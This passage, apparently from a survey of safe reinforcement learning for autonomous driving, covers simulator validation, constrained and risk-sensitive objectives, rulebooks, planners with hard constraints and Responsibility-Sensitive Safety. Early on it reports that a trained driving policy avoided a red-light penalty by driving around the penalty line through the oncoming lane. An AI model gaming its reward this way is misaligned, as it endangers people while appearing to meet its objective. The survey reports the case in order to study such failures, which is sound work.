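All these results depend on the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. Suppose extensive testing has shown that a policy $\pi$'s crash probability on the road, $p$, differs from its crash probability in the simulator, $\hat p$, by less than $10^{-9}$. The developer then replaces $\pi$ with a new policy $\pi'$, which has a $10^{-8}$ chance of doing something so odd that people nearby misjudge it and a crash follows. In the overtaking example, it might pull halfway out and then hesitate, so that the oncoming driver swerves.

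The old policy never did this, so the validation never tested how simulated drivers respond to it. If they brake calmly, the simulation will show no crash. The simulator's estimate for $\pi'$ is then wrong by ten times the permitted error, even though its estimate for $\pi$ was accurate.

The argument shows only that the validation might not carry over to a new policy. But the concern is greater than the example suggests when the policy is trained in the simulator. Training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so the policy tends to exploit the simulator's errors.

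Sisask and colleagues observed this at traffic lights. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalises any car that crosses it. Their policy learned to avoid the penalty by driving round the line through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others occurred because the training and test simulators define running a light differently.

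They also found behaviour that was harmless among copies of the policy but could surprise a person. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road while another approached a stop line on a side road. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the tests the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. Copies of a single policy can settle on any convention that avoids collisions, but a human driver following the car on the main road would not expect it to stop for traffic on a side road. A self-play simulator cannot reveal this danger, because every car in it follows the same convention.

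### What validation against road data can add

One reply is to check the simulated drivers against recordings of real ones. O'Kelly and colleagues built their traffic model this way, and cite earlier work showing that such models reproduce human speeds, lane changes and hard braking. But these behaviours are common, whereas Liu and Feng point out that dangerous behaviour may have a probability of around $10^{-6}$, so even a tiny absolute error in the model could be fatal. Like test miles driven before a software change, recordings also don't show how people would respond to new behaviour.

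Another reply is to make the policy drive more like people, so that it stays close to situations for which recordings exist. *SPACeR* (2025) trains its policy through self-play but bases part of the reward on a model of human driving. It argues that policies which only maximise reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues likewise suggest combining self-play with imitation to bridge the gap between simulation and the road. On a benchmark of simulated traffic, their policy already resembles human drivers more closely than several models trained on human data do. However, they tested it only in simulation, so they make no claim about its safety on real roads.

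Their experience also shows how hard it is to trust a simulator at very low crash rates. As the policy improved, extremely rare bugs came to dominate the remaining incidents. For example, gaps in the mapped road surface, some less than a millimetre wide, made the simulator record that a car had left the road. The researchers found such errors by watching videos of the incidents, then fixed the code. This method can catch crashes that the simulator records by mistake, but not crashes that it misses because its simulated drivers respond too sensibly, since those leave no incident to watch.

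More computing power cannot remove errors in the simulator. At Gigaflow's speed, a single computer could simulate three billion hours of driving in about 340 days. If no fatal crash occurred, that would support 95% confidence that the fatal crash rate is below $10^{-9}$ per hour, but only in the simulated world. If the simulator underestimates the true rate by $10^{-7}$ per hour, another three billion simulated hours would not reveal the error.

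O'Kelly and colleagues note that their search can find dangerous situations in simulation even when the traffic model's probabilities are wrong, and an engineer can fix those failures without knowing exactly how common they are. They see their estimates of risk as complementary to formal proofs. Their method works on any car, including one driven by a neural network that nobody can inspect, but it is most useful when the traffic model is accurate. A proof about a component can still hold when traffic changes, but it requires a precise description of the system and of what counts as correct driving. They illustrate how hard that description is to write with a car that runs a red light, without harming anyone, to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind.

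## Changing the objective: cost limits, tail risk and ranked rules

Better sampling and faster simulators don't change the objective, which is still a single average that trades progress against crashes. A designer can instead remove crashes from the reward and limit them separately. The whole policy, including its safety, still has to come from training, but the designer no longer has to decide how much progress would offset a crash.

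### A separate limit on crashes

A constrained Markov decision process gives each drive two numbers, a reward $R(\bar s)$ for progress and comfort and a cost $C(\bar s)$ for whatever the designer wants to limit. The task is then

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\bar s\sim P_\theta}[R(\bar s)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\bar s\sim P_\theta}[C(\bar s)]\le d$$

If $C$ is 1 for a drive with a crash and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the crash probability $p$, and $d$ is the highest crash probability the designer will accept. Setting this limit is more direct than setting a penalty. In Massiani and colleagues' example, a limit of $d=0.1$ produces the 10% failure rate that no penalty reliably produced.

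The best policy under such a limit tends to use up the whole allowance. In the overtaking example, the reckless policy crashes once in a million drives, so with a limit of $10^{-7}$ the best combination of the two policies uses the reckless one on one drive in ten. This raises the score from 0.9 to 0.91.

The most common way to solve the problem puts the limit back into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$:

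$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d)$$

This is the Lagrangian method. The training program simulates a batch of drives with the current policy and averages their costs to get an estimate $\hat C$. It then updates the multiplier,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat C-d)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size, so $\lambda$ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy has room to spare. Finally, it adjusts the policy to increase the average of $R-\lambda C$ and starts again with a new batch.

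In that last step, $\lambda$ does the same job as the crash penalty $r$, but the program searches for its value, which helps when violations are common. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. The robot ignored the boundary when the penalty coefficient was fixed at 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was fixed at 5.

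When crashes are rare, the search for $\lambda$ becomes erratic. The reckless policy is better until $\lambda$ reaches 100,000. With a limit of $10^{-7}$, reaching that value in about 1,000 updates takes a step size of about $1.1\times10^8$. If each batch has 10,000 drives, 99% of batches contain no crash and lower $\lambda$ by 11, while nearly all the others contain one crash and raise it by about 11,000. After roughly ten of these increases, training switches to defensive driving. The crashes stop, and $\lambda$ gradually falls until the reckless policy is better again.

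### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method guarantees that a policy meets the limit only once training has converged. In the robot experiments, a Lagrangian baseline stayed close to its limit until the robot learned to run, and then the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept some simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward.

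Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy near the limit too. From a batch of drives, the program estimates how a small change to the parameters would affect the average reward and the average cost. It then looks for the change that raises the reward most while keeping the predicted cost within $d$. The average difference between the new and old policies' action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, must also be at most $\delta$. Inside this "trust region" the predictions are accurate enough to use. The program computes a new multiplier at every update instead of raising it slowly from zero. If no permitted change meets the limit, the program takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost.

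Their guarantee for an exact update is

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts the costs of later steps, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state.

The bound can be very loose. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied a variant of CPO to lane keeping with $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.001$, a cost of 100 for leaving the lane and a limit of 1. These values make the extra term about $17\epsilon$. If the new policy raises the chance of leaving the lane by one percentage point in a single state, $\epsilon$ is at least 1, and the bound allows an expected cost of 18. Costs in practice usually stay far below this, as the robot experiments showed, but the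 proof does not guarantee it.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) instead updates the policy to improve the reward, then uses a projection to bring it back within the limit. The projection corrects the policy's parameters during training, unlike a safety layer, which corrects single actions while the car is driving.

### What an expected-cost limit permits

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still crash. If the limit is $d=0.01$ crashes per drive, a policy that crashes once in a hundred drives meets it exactly. The limits in published driving experiments are of this order. The lane-keeping limit of 1, with a cost of 100 per departure, allows about one departure in a hundred drives. Wen and colleagues also trained three cars to cross a junction, with a cost of 50 per collision and a limit of 5, which allows about one collision in ten drives. Both figures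 ignore discounting, which would allow somewhat more. They write of the junction results that "the closer to the limit, the better", because safety and quick crossing conflict.

Lowering the limit on crash probability to $10^{-9}$ per drive again requires estimating the probability of a rare event. By the $3/p$ rule, checking that the current policy meets this limit takes about three billion drives without a crash. Gigaflow could produce them in about two and a half days, but the policy changes at every update, and each version needs its own estimate.

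With smaller batches, the constraint has almost no influence. A batch without a crash gives an estimated cost of zero. It also gives no information about which changes would make a crash more likely, unless the program has kept some memory of earlier crashes. CPO then takes whatever step raises the reward. The variance argument against large penalties also applies to a Lagrangian program, because it multiplies each crash by a $\lambda$ that has grown as large as $r$.

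### Costs that register danger before a crash

A cost that is nonzero on more drives is easier to estimate. The usual choice in traffic is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and path. If it falls below two seconds in one drive in a hundred, about 10,000 drives are enough to estimate that rate to within 10%, compared with $10^{11}$ drives for crashes at a rate of $10^{-9}$. Achiam and colleagues did something similar when they added to the cost a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

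Li and Okhrin calculated each road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm, then combined these risks into a single cost. On 75 Waymo scenes not used in training, an agent trained without this cost imposed an average risk of 0.398 on other road users. Their full agent reduced this to 0.099 with a cost limit of 1 and to 0.071 with a limit of 0.6.

However, the constraint alone does not explain the improvement. An agent with the same cost subtracted from its reward as a penalty reached 0.158. A constrained agent without memory of earlier time steps did worse at the strictest limit, with 0.213, and its risk did not fall steadily as the limit tightened. Even this denser cost was close to zero most of the time, so the full agent depended on replaying risky moments. Results varied widely between scenes, and the researchers assumed reliable perception.

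A limit on such a proxy guarantees nothing about crashes unless the relationship between the two is known, which was also the objection to counting near misses. The proxy can also miss danger entirely. In one scene, the agent trained without the cost came up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, steered aside until its time to collision became infinite, and then tried to overtake with an uncomfortably small gap. A cost based on time to collision alone would not have penalised this, because the two paths no longer crossed. Summing the cost over a drive also lets a policy offset a high cost at a junction with low costs on quiet stretches.

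### The worst 1% of drives

A designer can also replace the average with a measure of the worst outcomes. If $Z$ is the loss from a drive, the conditional value at risk at level $q$ is the mean loss in the worst fraction $q$ of drives. It equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z)=\min_c\Bigl\{c+\tfrac1q\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(Z-c,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

This form also works when many drives have the same loss. The measure can distinguish between policies with the same average loss. If one policy has a loss of 0.01 on every drive and another has a loss of 1 on one drive in a hundred and nothing on the others, both average 0.01, but over the worst 1% of drives the first averages 0.01 and the second averages 1.

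Averaging loss over the worst 1% of drives does much less for very rare crashes. Suppose a crash has probability $10^{-6}$ and a loss of $r$, and every other drive has zero loss. The worst 1% of a million drives is 10,000 drives, of which one is a crash. Their mean loss is $10^{-4}r$, only 100 times the plain expectation of $10^{-6}r$. This factor is the same for every policy that crashes in fewer than 1% of drives, so the measure ranks these policies exactly as the plain expectation does.

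Shrinking the tail to the worst millionth makes the measure equal to $r$, but then only one drive in a million contributes to the estimate. At the extreme, the designer could judge a policy by its single worst outcome, which Wen and colleagues list as "maximin". This does little to separate policies in traffic, because a boxed-in car may be hit whatever it does, so every policy that drives on a busy road has much the same worst outcome. Tail-risk measures are most useful for outcomes that are bad but frequent enough to sample, such as hard braking or short gaps.

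### Limits on every drive and in every state

An expected-cost limit allows one drive to far exceed the limit if others stay below it. Suppose the designer allows an average of one second per drive at less than a safe following distance. A policy that tailgates for 100 seconds in one drive out of a hundred, and not at all in the others, meets that limit. A stricter constraint requires each drive to stay within one second with probability one.

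Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, achieve this by making the remaining budget part of the state. At the start of the drive the budget $z_0$ is one second, and each step subtracts the cost just incurred:

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c(s_t,a_t)$$

(The version for discounted costs also rescales the budget at each step.) While $z_t$ is at least zero, the car earns its normal reward. Once it exceeds the budget, a prohibitive penalty replaces the reward. The policy takes the remaining budget as an input, so it can drive more cautiously as the budget runs low. Sootla and colleagues prove that the enlarged problem satisfies the Bellman equation, the recursive relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that follow, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it. They claim only that this "moves us closer" to constraints that hold almost surely.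 For the constraints to hold, a policy that meets the budget in every possible drive must exist, and training must find it. The penalty is infinite in the ideal case, but a numerical program needs a finite one.

State-wise constraints are stricter still and apply at every moment instead of to a total. Let $h(s)$ be positive when the car violates a condition, for instance by overlapping an obstacle. It isn't enough to require $h(s_t)\le0$ now. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so if a wall is 30 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car is already lost although it has touched nothing. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning therefore estimates the worst violation that still lies ahead under the best possible driving:

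$$V(s)=\min_\pi\ \max_{t\ge0}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

A state is feasible if $V(s)\le0$, and the policy may choose only actions that lead to feasible states. If the world is deterministic, $V$ is exact and the car starts in a feasible state, this restriction keeps the car safe forever.

All three conditions are hard to meet on the road. If a pedestrian might step out at any moment, "every possible future" includes that one, and the set of feasible states may become too small to drive in. A neural network learns $V$ from sampled states and can be wrong in states it has rarely seen, including dangerous ones. The proof applies to the exact function, so with a learned approximation, safety in rare events still depends on the network's errors.

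### Ranked rules

Setting limits still requires the designer to choose numbers, but ranking the objectives removes this choice for the most important ones. Under a lexicographic order, the program compares two options on the highest-ranked objective and uses the next one only to break a tie. If avoiding collisions ranks above comfort, no gain in comfort can make up for a collision.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a scheme, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rule is a function that assigns each possible outcome a degree of violation, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might measure how long the car was speeding, so a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as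 outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. When the rules form a single ranked list, this is the lexicographic order. No outcome is forbidden, because sometimes every option is bad and the car still has to choose one.

Their test of an unavoidable collision shows how much the car's choice depends on the ranking. A car travelling at 9.5 metres per second suddenly detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs almost 13 metres to stop and will hit one of them. If it stays in its lane, it hits a vehicle driving against the direction of traffic. If it swerves, it hits one driving correctly in the opposite lane, but at a lower speed because it has more distance to brake.

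If the only rule is to minimise impact speed in any collision, the planner swerves. If there are two rules, and collisions for which the car is at fault are treated as worse than those that others cause, it stays in its lane and accepts the harder impact. Censi and colleagues present this second rulebook as expressing the idea of responsibility in RSS. The ranking is absolute, so no gain in comfort can justify a collision, and no reduction in impact speed can justify choosing an at-fault collision over one that someone else causes. Whoever orders the rules has to accept both consequences, and the researchers think public regulation should settle the priorities for safety and liability.

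A full ranking also takes a lot of work. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and the researchers estimated that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. Rules of equal rank can be combined as a weighted sum, so rules within a group can still be traded off against each other. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that rulebooks handle the hierarchy while the car is driving but need explicit documentation at design time.

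Rulebooks suit a planner that can compute and compare the violations of each candidate path. They are harder to use as a training objective, because a policy produces a distribution of drives, not a single path. If the top rule is to minimise crash probability, a car that stays parked ranks above any car that drives, however small the difference in risk. A threshold such as "below $10^{-9}$" would solve this, but the program would have to estimate whether a policy meets it.

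### What driving experiments have measured

Constrained training reduces violations in simulation from a high starting level. In the lane-keeping test by Wen and colleagues, four simulated cars trained with a cost limit stayed in their lane at 50 km/h throughout training in all five runs. PPO, a standard algorithm without a cost limit, left the lane several times. At the junction, PPO ended with an average cost of about 30 against the limit of 5. The constrained policies stayed near the limit and also earned more reward, so the limit seems to have helped training avoid a poor solution.

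*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines an expected-cost limit with a condition on each state. A second network predicts whether the next five states will stay within rules on speed, heading and time to collision. Each constraint has its own multiplier, so the condition on each state acts as another adjustable penalty during training, without a proof that every state is safe.

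The tests used 20 unseen road maps in the MetaDrive simulator, with frequent accidents and obstacles, and a cost of 1 for each collision or lane departure. PPO reached its destination in 71% of drives at an average cost of 15.25. Adding a Lagrangian cost limit cut the cost to 2.56 but reduced arrivals to 63%. The two-constraint method reached 91% at a cost of 1.31, the best of the nine methods compared, though it still averaged more than one violation per drive. At junctions and roundabouts it had higher costs than one of the other methods, partly because other vehicles ran into it while it waited to give way.

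Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, used recorded traffic from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets. They trained five constrained algorithms, each with and without an extra network that predicts how many steps remain until the next violation. The policy also receives this prediction as input. Collisions and leaving the road each have a cost of 2, and success means reaching the destination. The table gives averages over 1,000 validation scenes, without the prediction and then with it.

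| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

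Only P3O, which turns the limit into a penalty term, improved on both measures in both datasets. Even with the prediction, it left the road in 9% of Waymo scenes and 8% of nuPlan scenes. Replaying the recorded human drives gave a cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan. The lowest cost in the table for each dataset is about seven times the human cost on Waymo and 16 times on nuPlan.

Performance under the constraint also depended on conditions matching those in training. Slight noise in the simulated lidar raised the cost of plain CPO from about 2 to over 10, although the version with the prediction stayed below 3. On nuPlan, TRPO-PID without the prediction had a cost of 2.49 when trained on nuPlan data, but 9.70 when trained on Waymo data.

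Each of these policies trained for 3.84 million steps, or about 107 hours of driving at ten steps per second. Gigaflow's policy was trained to maximise ordinary expected reward, but on nearly 800,000 times as much driving, and it rarely collided in its Waymo-based scenes. The simulators and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that the amount of training has mattered at least as much as the form of the objective. The constrained experiments were all far too small to measure a crash rate of one in a million drives, let alone one in a billion.

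## Learned goals with a planner under hard constraints

A cost limit or a ranked list of rules changes what a network learns, but the finished network can still output any action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the safety constraints to apply whatever the network had learned, so they split the driving policy into two functions:

$$\pi_\theta=\pi^{(T)}\circ\pi_\theta^{(D)}$$

The learned function $\pi_\theta^{(D)}$ maps the state to a set of goals, or "Desires", such as a target speed or letting a particular car go first. The planner $\pi^{(T)}$, which is not learned, turns the Desires into a cost function and searches for the lowest-cost short path that satisfies fixed safety constraints.

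This split would remove the variance problem if the constraints prevented every crash. The variance would then come only from the ordinary scores and could not exceed 1, whereas it is about a billion with a crash probability of $10^{-9}$ and a penalty of a billion.

### The double merge

The paper's main example is a stretch of road where vehicles arrive from the left and the right, and some on each side have to cross to the other before the next junction. The Desires for this manoeuvre are a target speed $v$, a lateral position $l$ and a label for each of the $n$ other cars. The lateral position runs from 1 to 4 in steps of a half, where whole numbers are lane centres and halves are lane boundaries. Each label is "give way", "take way" or "offset", which means keeping a distance from the other car. With eight other cars, there are nearly 46,000 combinations of position and labels for each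 target speed.

The planner describes a path by ten future positions $(x_i,y_i)$, spaced $\tau=0.1$ seconds apart. Each Desire adds a term to the path's cost. The speed term is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{10}\Bigl(v-\frac{\lVert(x_i,y_i)-(x_{i-1},y_{i-1})\rVert}{\tau}\Bigr)^2$$

If the target is 15 metres per second and the car covers 1.4 metres per step, it is 1 metre per second too slow, which adds a penalty of 1 for each of the nine intervals. The lateral term is the sum of the distances from each of the ten positions to the desired place in the lane.

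For the labels, the planner compares its own path with the other car's predicted path. Let $i$ be the earliest step at which the car comes close to a point on that predicted path, and let $j$ be the step at which the other car reaches the same point. Writing $[z]_+$ for the larger of $z$ and zero, the costs are

$$\text{give way: }[\tau(j-i)+0.5]_+\qquad\text{take way: }[\tau(i-j)+0.5]_+$$

Both formulas require a gap of half a second. If the car arrives at step 6 and the other at step 4, the gap is only 0.2 seconds, so "give way" costs 0.3. Under "take way" the car should have arrived half a second before the other, so the cost is 0.7. Arriving at step 9 would reduce the "give way" cost to zero. The "offset" cost penalises paths that come close to each other. The planner adds these terms with chosen weights and can include another for smoothness.

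The hard constraints are separate from this sum. No position may lie off the roadway, and $(x_i,y_i)$ may not be close to another car's predicted position at step $j$ if $i$ and $j$ are nearly equal. Suppose the network chooses "take way" for a car that is certain to arrive first. Every path that follows this label would break a constraint, so the planner has to depart from the label and accept the added cost. A bad Desire should therefore make the drive awkward but not dangerous.

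### The options graph

A drive through the double merge takes about 250 steps because the car prepares for 300 metres and merges over another 100, all at 16 metres per second. The variance of the gradient estimate grows with the number of steps, even if crashes never happen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce this variance with an options graph, which breaks the choice of Desires into a series of small decisions.

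The top of the graph separates preparing for the merge from merging. The policy next decides whether to change lane to the left or right or stay in its lane. If it changes lane, it then chooses "go", "push" or "stay". For a move from lane 2 to lane 3, "go" sets the lateral position to 3 and "stay" sets it to 2, while "push" sets it to 2.5, so the car aims for the line between the lanes to force its way in. The policy then chooses whether to accelerate, slow down or hold its speed, and finally labels the other cars one by one.

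Once the policy has chosen to change lane and go, training can evaluate the labels on episodes of two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 steps instead of 250. The decision to change lane still affects the whole drive, but the policy can make it once a second, or about 25 times per drive. An engineer can also read off the chosen manoeuvre, which is hard with a network that outputs steering angles.

### A demonstration without crash rates

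Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate human drivers. Recordings do not show a driver's choices in the graph, but the researchers could infer the "give way" and "take way" labels from which car ended up ahead. For some other decisions, training increased the probability that the graph assigned to the path the human took.

They then used policy gradient training in a simulator initialised by imitation. They divided the simulated cars into two groups and trained one against the other, which they held fixed. When training converged, they swapped the groups and continued for ten rounds.

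The simulator, planner, sensing software and human driving data were all proprietary. The paper calls the result "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment" and provides videos, but it reports no crash rate and does not compare the method with others. Its claim to "always ensure functional safety" therefore rests only on the argument about constraints.

### Why each plan can be safe and the drive still end in a crash

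A path can satisfy every constraint and still make a crash inevitable. A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ and braking at $a$ needs $v/a$ seconds and $v^2/2a$ metres to stop (Fraichard, 2007, *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*). At 16 metres per second, with braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 2 seconds and 16 metres, but the 2016 planner's path covers only one second.

Suppose the car is 17 metres behind a stationary vehicle and has no room to swerve. Ignoring any safety margin, the planner can hold the car's speed, because the planned path ends after 16 metres. One step later the gap is 15.4 metres, and the car can no longer stop in time. The planner still has paths that satisfy its constraints, because full braking takes the car only 12 metres in the next second. At the end of that second, the car is short of the stationary vehicle but still moving at 8 metres per second. A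 well-trained policy would have lowered the target speed earlier, but then safety depends on the learned policy again.

A longer path would fix this example. Fraichard notes that when nothing else moves, a vehicle only needs to plan as far ahead as the time it takes to stop. In moving traffic, an unavoidable collision can lie beyond any fixed planning horizon, so he argues that a vehicle must stay out of inevitable collision states, from which every possible path ends in a collision.

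Fraichard also gives a reason to distrust a collision-free record. Several robotic museum guides had operated among crowds without noticeable collisions, although their methods could not guarantee safety around moving people. He conjectured that the robots had avoided collisions only because visitors took care to keep out of their way.

The 2016 design lacks recursive feasibility. A planner that replans at every step has this property if, whenever a plan satisfying all the constraints exists now, one will also exist at every later step. *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) proves recursive feasibility for lane keeping on a road of constant curvature.

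The usual proof takes the current plan, drops the step just executed and adds a new one at the end. This works if the old plan ended in a state from which the vehicle can always continue safely. In *CIAO* (2020), a motion planner for robots, every plan ends at a standstill, so the added step is to stay there. The proof assumes that obstacles stay inside the space predicted for them and that nothing later enters the place where the robot has stopped.

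Stopping in the middle of a merge is not necessarily safe. *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model* (2020) notes that the standard approach would require computing safe final states for the entire road network, and says this is why few papers on motion planning for cars address safe final states. Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, define safe states recursively instead. They start with standing still behind a stopped vehicle as a safe state, then count any state as safe if the car can reach another safe state from it without a collision. Planners that always keep a verified emergency manoeuvre in reserve use the same idea.

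Any such proof still needs assumptions about how people will behave. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for a driving planner, but assumes that human drivers will not act very irrationally or with hostile intent beyond the planning horizon.

The 2016 planner puts no condition on where its path ends, and the paper gives no rule for what to do if no path satisfies the constraints. The planner also checks each path against only one predicted path for each other car, so an unexpected swerve can invalidate the check. RSS instead assumes limits on what other drivers can do.

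### Planners that check or repair learned proposals

Many later systems have the network propose a complete path and use a non-learned planner to check or repair it. An early example, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), drove a real car in San Francisco. Its network learned from 300 hours of human driving. A rule-based layer checks each proposed path for physical feasibility, traffic violations and collisions with the predicted positions of other road users. If the path fails, the layer generates alternatives that hold a speed, follow another vehicle or make an emergency stop. Of the alternatives that pass the same checks, it picks the one closest to the network's proposal.

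In simulation, the rule-based layer cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, and it kept them low even when the network had trained on little data. It also increased passive driving by 29.5%, meaning that the car fell behind the recorded human driver and drove much more slowly. The car still had one collision every 350 kilometres on average, although the count includes passing within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the road's edge.

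On public roads, the car covered just over 150 miles with a safety driver, and the layer was in control 7.9% of the time. That distance is too short to confirm the simulated result, because a car averaging 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles would drive 150 miles without one about half the time.

One simulated failure shows what can happen without recursive feasibility. A path that had passed the checks took the car close to the dividing line. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and from that position the layer could no longer find a path with a comfortable gap.

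Other designs keep the 2016 division between goals and paths but learn both. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2025) trains one policy to choose subgoals every few steps and another to drive towards them. The method blocks subgoals with a high predicted risk of collision, but a network still produces the motion.

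Planners tested on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, receive the true positions of other road users and a detailed map. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compares published scores with those of hand-written planners. The table shows scores out of 100 for simulations in which other vehicles react to the car.

| Planner | Standard scenarios | Hard scenarios |
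|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| Look's best planner here (hand-written) | 90.4 | 79.3 |

Planners that combine learning and rules score highest, but the scores also reward progress and comfort, so they don't measure crash rate. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) found that the Diffusion Planner on its own collided in 68 of the standard scenarios (about 7%).

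The network itself can provide some of the benefit of refinement. *G2DP* (2026) uses a grid over space and time to guide a similar generator as it produces a path. Refinement then adds only 4.1 points on the hard scenarios, compared with 12.8 for the Diffusion Planner.

Adding a planner can improve a driving score even without safety constraints. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, keep only the last point of a learned path and compute a smooth route to it. This resembles the division between Desires and a planner, except that their planner has no collision constraint. It raised the score of one end-to-end model from 18.1 to 31.0 out of 100 in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recorded drives. On part of the test set, the share of path points that broke limits on acceleration, jerk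 or turning fell from 44% to zero. Much of the benefit of adding a planner may therefore come from giving the car a path it can follow.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CLRE, a system that adds a collision check to an end-to-end model without changing the model. Using the model's path as a reference, an optimiser starts from several manoeuvres and produces three-second candidate paths. CLRE rejects any that come within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position and executes the best-scoring of the rest. If none is left, the car follows the centre of its route at its current speed. A radar can lower that speed or trigger full braking.

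They tested it on 220 simulated routes from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of difficult traffic situations. Collisions fell from 117 to 97, which is still 5.6 per kilometre, and the driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing the collision check raised collisions from 10 to 17. Removing the reward for progress cut collisions to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22. Even with the hard check, the balance between progress and safety therefore depends on the weights in the planner's cost function.

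CLRE also measures how often a planner finds no acceptable path. Every candidate failed the check in 11.2% of the planning steps examined when the check used only the most likely prediction for each road user. When Hu and colleagues required clearance from every prediction with a probability of at least 10%, the figure rose to 22.6%, so they kept the weaker check. A more thorough search almost always gave the same result, which suggests that the optimiser rarely missed an acceptable path. Hu and colleagues say that the check is not a formal safety certificate, because wrong predictions can invalidate it. Planning alone takes about 100 milliseconds per step, which is too slow for real-time use at 20 steps per second.

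Look's HUGSIM experiment separates the planner's errors from those of perception and prediction. He replaced the learned planner of UniAD, an end-to-end model, with sixteen textbook planners that used UniAD's own detections and forecasts. Nine of them beat the learned planner's score of 32.0, and the best scored 41.8. The best planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It brought no improvement against cars that steered towards the vehicle, because UniAD did not forecast the turn.

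UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look did not repeat the runs with the true positions of the other cars, so nobody yet knows how many of those crashes better planning could have prevented.

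## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: formal rules for distance and response

The RSS rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2017 assume limits on what other drivers may reasonably do, such as a maximum braking rate, instead of forecasting what they will do. The rules require only that a car never *cause* a crash, because no car can protect itself when it is boxed in.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is based on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS expresses five everyday driving rules mathematically: do not hit the car in front; do not cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where visibility is limited; and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

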